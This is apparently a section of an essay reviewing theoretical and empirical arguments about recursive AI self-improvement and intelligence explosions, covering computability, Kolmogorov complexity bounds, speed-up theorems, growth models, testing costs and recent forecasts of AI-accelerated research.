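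In 2012 the computer scientist Wiedermann used this hierarchy to argue against superintelligence, which he took to mean the ability to solve problems that people could not solve even in principle. He modeled a mind as a computer that exchanges messages with its surroundings, never has to stop, and can receive "advice". Advice is extra text that depends only on how much input the machine has read, and it may be impossible for any algorithm to produce.

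The right advice would let a machine solve the halting problem. For programs of n bits, the advice identifies the one that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs that program and counts its steps. Any n-bit program still running after that many steps will never stop. Larger amounts of advice let machines solve harder problems, so in theory there are infinitely many levels of machine above any human level.

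Wiedermann places human intelligence at or below Σ₂. One of his reasons is Penrose's view of what mathematicians can do. Another is that people change their minds about a hard question before they settle on an answer, and machines allowed to do the same can handle questions at this level. He argues that AI will not exceed this level. Nobody knows how to obtain the advice, and faster computers can't replace it, because the longest running times grow faster than any computable function.

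The mathematics of these machines is sound, but it doesn't establish which level human intelligence is at. A pocket calculator is also "at or below Σ₂", and Wiedermann says that people need not be able to solve every problem at that level. The levels classify infinite collections of questions. If a mathematician proves that one particular program never stops, the proof doesn't show the mathematician's level, because a machine that always gives the same answer can be right about any single case. Placing people above the decidable level would require showing that they could answer every question in some undecidable collection.

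As far as anyone knows, people, calculators and AI systems are all at the bottom of the hierarchy, and they differ in speed, reliability and knowledge. Yampolskiy reports that Wiedermann expects future machines to solve the same problems people can solve, but much faster and more reliably. A machine that did this for every intellectual task would already meet Good's definition.

The halting problem also leaves much room for improvement, because people can settle it for many machines even though no general method exists. Wiedermann gives the example of a Turing machine with five states and two symbols that runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape before stopping. When he wrote, nobody knew whether another machine of this size ran longer and still stopped. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none does, and the proof assistant Coq checked the proof.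 Anyone can now find out whether any of the trillions of machines of this size stops on a blank tape by running it for that many steps.

### How much a closed system can learn

A lack of information might also limit a self-improving program. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, discusses an objection of this kind based on *Kolmogorov complexity*, also called *algorithmic complexity*. The algorithmic complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A text of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

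Mahoney's bound applies to the self-improving programs that he defined, in which each version outputs the next on the input −1. It follows from a simple recipe for reconstructing the nth version:

1. Write a program that contains the shortest description of P₁ and the number n.
2. Have it produce P₁, run P₁ on −1 to get P₂, run P₂ on −1 to get P₃, and continue until it reaches Pₙ.
3. This program needs K(P₁) bits for the first version, about log₂ n bits for the number, a few more to mark where the number ends, and a fixed number c for the instructions.

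Since the shortest program for Pₙ can't be longer than this one,

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

After a billion rewrites, the two terms that depend on n come to about 40 bits, the size of five letters of plain text. The bound assumes that the chain is deterministic and receives no outside input. Yampolskiy takes the bound to imply that only a "very limited amount of knowledge gain" would be possible in practice.

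A cruder version of the objection is false. *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 post to the mailing list SL4, lists among the arguments against recursive self-improvement that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. De Blanc replied with a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in the copy. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some of the copies must be more complex. The first such copy is also more complex than the machine that produced it. McCabe (2008), replying to de Blanc on the same list, called the example correct but irrelevant, because complexity isn't what people want from an AI. He noted that a billion computers are not much more complex than one, but are far more useful.

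The prime-testing programs show how little a program's ability depends on its complexity. If each version doubles the range of numbers it can handle, a billion rewrites raise the score from 1 to 2^1,000,000,000, while the complexity rises by at most 40 bits plus a constant. The program without a size limit outperforms all of these versions and is simpler than nearly all of them.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, another LessWrong post, answers a version of the objection from Twitter. Anton had argued that a more intelligent program predicts more of the world and must therefore be more complex, so no program could write a more intelligent successor. The post disputes that better prediction requires more complexity. A short program can specify an ideal way of learning from evidence, and a bad predictor can be extremely complex because a full description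 of it has to include all its peculiar mistakes. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and joins them with straight lines. The second uses the equation of a parabola and is both shorter and more accurate.

Another participant pointed out that Anton may have assumed the first program was already the shortest possible at its level of accuracy, so any better program would have to be longer. But human programmers are very unlikely to have written the shortest possible program, so a real system would have room to improve without becoming more complex.

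Algorithmic complexity also does not measure running time. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, but it could not choose its first move in any practical amount of time. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in 2018, started with the rules of chess and played against itself. Within hours it was stronger than the leading chess program, Stockfish. Anyone with the training code and a record of the random choices could in principle reproduce the trained network by rerunning the training. If a short formula generated those choices, the network was hardly more complex than the code. A system can therefore improve greatly by working out the consequences of what it already contains, even if its algorithmic complexity hardly increases.

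A program's own complexity also limits what it can predict. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence and always stops, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every digit. A second program can generate that sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting a different digit. The sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, so a predictor that can eventually handle every sequence up to some complexity must itself be about that complex. A closed chain gains complexity only logarithmically, so it would take extremely long to reach a much higher level. The sequences in this proof are contrived, like the candidate that does the opposite of what the gate predicts, but some ordinary facts, such as today's weather, are equally out of reach for an isolated program.

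In Lu's minimal example, a person secretly chooses one of two goals, and nothing the system can observe depends on the choice. No system can be sure of pursuing the right goal, however much it can compute. But one truthful message from the person about the choice is enough, and the system can then work without further help.

Outside information raises Mahoney's bound by its own complexity. If the versions have received data D by the time the chain reaches Pₙ, and the recipe also records when each part arrived, the right-hand side gains a term K(D). McCabe observes that the input to any real device is hugely complex. *Is there a model for RSI?* itself estimates that a human brain learns about 10⁹ bits, starting from only 10⁷ bits of genetic information, so nearly everything an adult knows came from outside the genome. But data can raise the bound without improving the system; for example,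 a file of coin tosses is as complex as an encyclopedia of the same compressed size but far less useful.

Mahoney deliberately excluded outside information. Denis (2008), another member of the list, quotes in full an email in which Mahoney says that recursive self-improvement should use no information that was unavailable at the start. He therefore excludes machine learning, education and evolution. The bound is correct under that restriction, but it doesn't apply to an AI company whose models run experiments, read new papers and learn from users.

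Chen and colleagues describe a position paper in which Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it has informative feedback that matches the goal, broad enough experience and sufficient capacity. AlphaZero met these conditions because the rules of chess determine who has won, but a closed system that had to discover a new drug would have no such rules to check its results against. Chen and colleagues also report Zenil's result that language models can't improve without limit by training on their own output, unless they keep receiving outside signals or use a different, symbolic method of building models.

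### No fastest program, and one that is nearly fastest

A system that plays a game perfectly can't play it better. Yampolskiy makes this point about checkers, for which people have worked out optimal play. The system might still play faster, which raises the question of whether there is a limit to how much a program can speed up.

Some decidable problems have no fastest program. Blum proved in *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967) that for any computable speed-up, however large, there is a decidable problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that much on all but finitely many inputs. With an exponential speed-up, if one program needs T steps on a large input, another needs at most log₂ T. If the first takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, a second might take 65,536, a third 16 and a fourth 4.

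The speedups can't continue forever on the same input, because every program takes at least one step. Each new program may be faster than the last only on larger inputs, but the series of programs is endless and has no fastest one.

Blum constructed a problem for which every program has a much faster alternative on all but finitely many inputs. Self-improvement on this problem would never run out of better programs, but it might fail to find them, because Blum proved in 1971 that no algorithm can turn every program for the problem into such a faster one. Many ordinary tasks do have a speed limit. For example, adding two n-digit numbers takes at least about n steps because the program has to read the digits.

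A contrasting result seems to leave self-improvement almost nothing to do. Levin showed in 1973 that, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, a single search procedure is within a constant factor of the fastest program. The Gödel machine's proof searcher adapts this procedure, which shares out running time among all programs. Hutter extended the idea in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) to any problem with a precise specification. Hutter's procedure does three things at once:

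- It goes through all possible proofs, looking for one that some program p solves the problem on every input x within t(x) steps.
- It calculates these time limits for the current input to find the lowest.
- It runs the program with the lowest limit, and switches if a better one turns up.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c,

where s(x) is the time it takes to calculate the limit t(x). The numbers d and c depend on p and its proof, but not on x. On large enough inputs, if the limit is quick to calculate, Hutter's procedure is therefore about five times slower than the best provable program. A designer could write it once, and no provable rewrite could ever make it more than about five times faster on such inputs.

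The constants make this useless as a practical ceiling. The number c grows exponentially with the length of the proof, because the procedure must check shorter proofs first. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, c is at least around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Real proofs about software, such as the one for seL4, are far longer. All the speedups that programmers regard as progress fall within the running time that the theorem treats as a constant. Yampolskiy therefore calls this kind of search optimal in theory and infeasible in practice.

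Hutter's theorem is consistent with Blum's. For a problem of Blum's kind, some program is exponentially faster than Hutter's procedure on all large inputs. The procedure doesn't use the faster program because the proof system can't prove that the program is correct, or can't prove a limit on its running time that is both low and quick to calculate.

Experience can shrink the constant. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) adapts Levin's guarantees to language models, which propose likely solutions instead of going through programs in a fixed order. If training raises the probability the model assigns to a suitable program from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰, the factor by which the search multiplies that program's running time falls from 10³⁰¹ to about a million. A self-improving system can make enormous gains this way without contradicting the theorem about large inputs.

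### Forecasting whether a system will stall

Even if no ceiling is near, one might want to know in advance whether a particular system will reach a given level of ability. No algorithm can answer this for every self-improving program, and the prime-testing series provides a proof.

For any program a and input i, we can build a system that goes through the versions P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₁₀₀. After that, each rewrite only adds one to a counter k and checks whether a stops on i within k steps. Once that check succeeds, the system continues with P₁₀₁, P₁₀₂ and so on. It scores more than 100 at some point if and only if a stops on i. An algorithm that could tell, for every self-improving program, whether it will ever score more than 100 would therefore solve the halting problem.

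As with halting, an observer can eventually confirm that a system has passed 100, but may never be able to confirm that it has stalled for good. Lu similarly proves that no algorithm can always name a stage after which a process that revises its answers will stop changing them, even if each answer changes at most once. Stopping a run after several rounds without a higher score is therefore a rule that must fail for some systems. Lu adds that such a rule may still be reliable for a restricted family.

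None of this prevents forecasts about a particular system. We can prove that the original prime-testing series passes every level. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler that might make itself 20% faster the first time it processes its own code, 3% faster the second time, and no faster after a few more rounds. If the compiler is deterministic, we know that further rounds will change nothing once its output is identical to its input.

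Most forecasts also have a deadline. Whether a system will ever reach a given level can be undecidable over all systems, but it is decidable whether the system will get there within the next 10²⁵ steps, provided that the test for the level always stops, since one can run the system and look. This may give no advance warning, because no method can always predict the outcome of a long computation in far fewer steps than the computation takes. But particular computations often have shortcuts, and forecasters usually want a probability, which doesn't require a method that is right about every program. Lenski's group predicted the fitness of *E. coli* by extrapolating a power law, without any theorem about the genomes that would evolve, and the predictions were reasonably close.

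Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, as Yampolskiy summarises it, assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Researchers can test that assumption by measuring how much each generation of AI contributes to the next. The measurements may be noisy and the trend may change, but these are ordinary forecasting problems that would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

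## How the cost of checking affects the speed of an intelligence explosion

Chalmers's assumption of proportionate gains is one case of a simple growth equation. The equation can also help us assess LaForge's claim that the need for testing would keep self-improvement slow, which is the weak version of the impossibility argument.

### When growth fizzles and when it accelerates

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts with an equation that several recent models of AI progress use:

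dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is an AI system's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent r determines how much that rate increases as the system becomes more able. Doubling A doubles the rate if r = 1, raises it by about 41% if r = 0.5, and nearly triples it if r = 1.5.

It follows that each doubling of ability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the equation gives:

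| r | Second doubling | Third | Fifth | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 48 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

With r = 0.5, ability never stops rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 1.5, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many fit into 41 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach that point, because the equation would stop describing the system accurately first.

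For the case where AIs do the research, Ord adapts a formula from the economics of growth:

r = 1 + λ − β

A now measures how efficiently the AIs use computing power, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run. The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With λ = 0.7, growth accelerates if β is 0.4, stays exponential if β is 0.7 and slows if β is 1.

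Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that improvements get harder to find in most fields. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen.

The figures for chips don't rule out acceleration, though. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, so those 43 years include about 21.5 doublings, and each one made the next only about 14% more expensive in research. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as it might if the researchers were AIs running on the chips, progress would have sped up. (New chips also need factories, which extra researchers don't provide.)

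A stronger objection from Thorstad is that an intelligence explosion needs fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Fast growth often stops sooner. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

### The shortest possible round

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a self-improvement loop works in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each gain. If no round can be shorter than some fixed minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so there can be no singularity, however large the gain from each round.

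Ord illustrates the opposite case with a model that Solomonoff published in 1985. In this model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times keep halving, so computers become infinitely fast after four years.

If each round includes a month-long test, the rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round lasts one month. There is no singularity, but computers soon double in speed every month, becoming 4,096 times faster each year. LaForge is right that testing limits the speed of self-improvement, but the limit may be far too high to be reassuring.

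Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Designing a new way of manufacturing chips takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but the gains from that are limited while the model stays the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while rounds were getting shorter, continue exponentially once they reached their minimum length, and then level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

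### How many trials a round needs

A round also takes longer if its test needs more trials. Suppose an AI coding assistant fails on 16% of its tasks, and each round of improvement halves its failure rate. Let its ability, A, be the average number of tasks per failure, so A doubles every round. If testing took no time and all rounds were equally long, A would grow exponentially, with r = 1.

The success rate rises by 8 percentage points in the first round, then by 4, 2, 1 and so on. Each gain is half the one before, so detecting it with the simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality takes four times as many trials. The table uses the same error rates as before and compares a loop that can always run 1,000 paired tests a day with one that starts at 1,000 and quadruples its capacity every round.

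| Failure rate | Paired tests needed | Days at fixed capacity | Days if capacity quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% → 8% | 3,300 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 8% → 4% | 13,000 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 4% → 2% | 53,000 | 53 | 3.3 |
| 2% → 1% | 211,000 | 211 | 3.3 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 844,000 | 844 | 3.3 |
| 0.5% → 0.25% | 3.4 million | 3,400 | 3.3 |

At fixed capacity, the first four rounds take about nine months and the sixth takes more than nine years. For practical purposes the loop has stalled, although its proposer is still as productive as before. Each doubling of ability takes four times as long as the last, so the work required for testing has lowered r from 1 to −1.

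If capacity quadruples every round, the extra trials take no extra time and growth is exponential again. This could happen if the developers buy more computing power, or if the improvements reduce the computation each trial needs, for example by making the assistant faster. If capacity grew eightfold every round, each round would take half as long as the last, and r would be 2.

Counting only the tasks on which the two versions disagree also reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose the new version fixes half of the remaining failures and breaks nothing, so it wins every disagreement. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would win the first five disagreements by luck only once in 32 times. In the fifth round, 1,600 tasks have a 90% chance of producing five disagreements, so the developers need only 1,600 tasks instead of 844,000. The number of tasks needed then doubles with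 each later round instead of quadrupling.

More computers can run more trials at once, but they can't make a single trial shorter. If the assistant's tasks take a week each, the developers must wait at least a week for the results.

All these costs come from statistics and computing, and Rice's theorem supplies no number for any of them.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI companies test many of their ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong post, bases a version of the weak argument on this. It estimates very roughly that full automation could multiply the number of people working on AI by 100, but argues that these virtual researchers would not have enough computing power to test all their ideas.

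Whether this would hold them back depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. More researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They describe the effective amount of research, F, with a formula that combines research computing power, K, and labour, L. If both inputs have equal weight, it is

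F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and L then rises to 100 while K stays the same.

| σ | Effective research with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |
| 0.5 | almost twice as much |
| Close to 0 | hardly any more |

With σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the effective amount of research.

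Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily substitute computing power for researchers, they should respond by using much more of it per employee. In the model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power raises computing power per employee by about σ%.

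They obtained two conflicting estimates:

- If what matters is the total amount of computing power, σ is 2.58. Labour can then replace much of the computing power. AIs that did the research could cause an explosion on existing hardware, provided that λ is greater than β.
- If what matters is the number of experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More researchers would then be almost useless without more experiments, and an explosion on existing hardware would require improvements to get *easier* to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

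The two estimates differ because the largest training runs grew quickly. Although each unit of computing power got cheaper, the price of an experiment near the largest scale rose faster than wages.

We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how much OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, a third of what it spent on training, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. That assumption determines the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong." The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that computing is a bottleneck in the model.

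METR's more recent investigation, an 11-week study in 2026 of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, gives some support to the view that labour can replace computing power. (Whitfill co-wrote the report, which appears in the reading list of The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.) The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it regards that figure as very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

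So more AI labour seems to have sped up progress without faster growth in the computing power used for training. But this doesn't show how much more computing power went into experiments, so it isn't a direct measurement of σ.

Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress only doubled in speed. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. If the estimates are even roughly right, something other than labour is holding research back, perhaps a shortage of computing power or the wait for results.

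METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Fields where checking is cheap

A loop of twenty rounds takes less than a day if each round ends with a one-hour test, but 60 years if each ends with a three-year clinical trial. We should therefore expect AI to improve fastest in fields where a computer can check the answers.

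Mathematics is the clearest case. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but doesn't have to verify every step. The other 400 or so papers had no such proofs. If each took a mathematician a week to check, one person would need nearly eight years to check them all, and 400 people would need a week. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error.

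Progress is harder where no such check exists. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that training models on their own output works for code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and degrades where they can't. In one study in the survey, nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions mostly improved style, fluency and terminology, but improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. In another, models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse.

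In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects the world. In a July 2026 keynote, reproduced in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan took recursive self-improvement seriously but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

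An intelligence explosion could therefore be very uneven. An AI might become superhuman at proving theorems and writing fast code but still have to wait years to find out whether a drug is safe. In discussing efficiency, Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks where no algorithm can rate the results.

AI research includes some tasks that are easy to check and some that are hard. A computer can quickly measure whether a change makes a program faster, but finding out whether a new line of research was worth pursuing may take months. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay which says that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, while choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. METR warns that its measure of progress may overstate the real acceleration because it relies on tasks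 that are easy to check.

### Why forecasts differ

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

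Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, expects a longer wait. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040.

Lifland and colleagues base their forecast mainly on METR's findings, from which they calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If progress continues at its recent pace, they expect the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. So even a forecast of 2027 doesn't require r to be greater than 1, because they think the superhuman researcher is already close.

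These methods assume that nothing in the rest of the research process will stop the trend. Erdil's earlier arguments give some reasons to doubt this. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu both thought an intelligence explosion implausible at the time. Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil also thought that giving AI general agency might be much harder than giving it specialised skills.

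The two sides therefore disagree about how close current AI is to replacing researchers, and whether acceleration measured on easily checked tasks will carry over to tasks that are harder to check. They also disagree about how much depends on things that more AI researchers can't quickly provide, such as data and changes in other industries. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi takes a position in between and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

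None of these disagreements is about decidability. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and even his version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR later reported. By November, after new measurements, all three thought such a researcher likely in 2027.

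More measurements may not settle the question soon. Ord warns that a period of accelerating growth can't show whether the acceleration will last, and that small differences in r or in the length of a round can completely change the outcome. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long their rounds take. It would also help to know whether AI is speeding up work that takes months to judge. If it is, Erdil's doubts would be harder to maintain.
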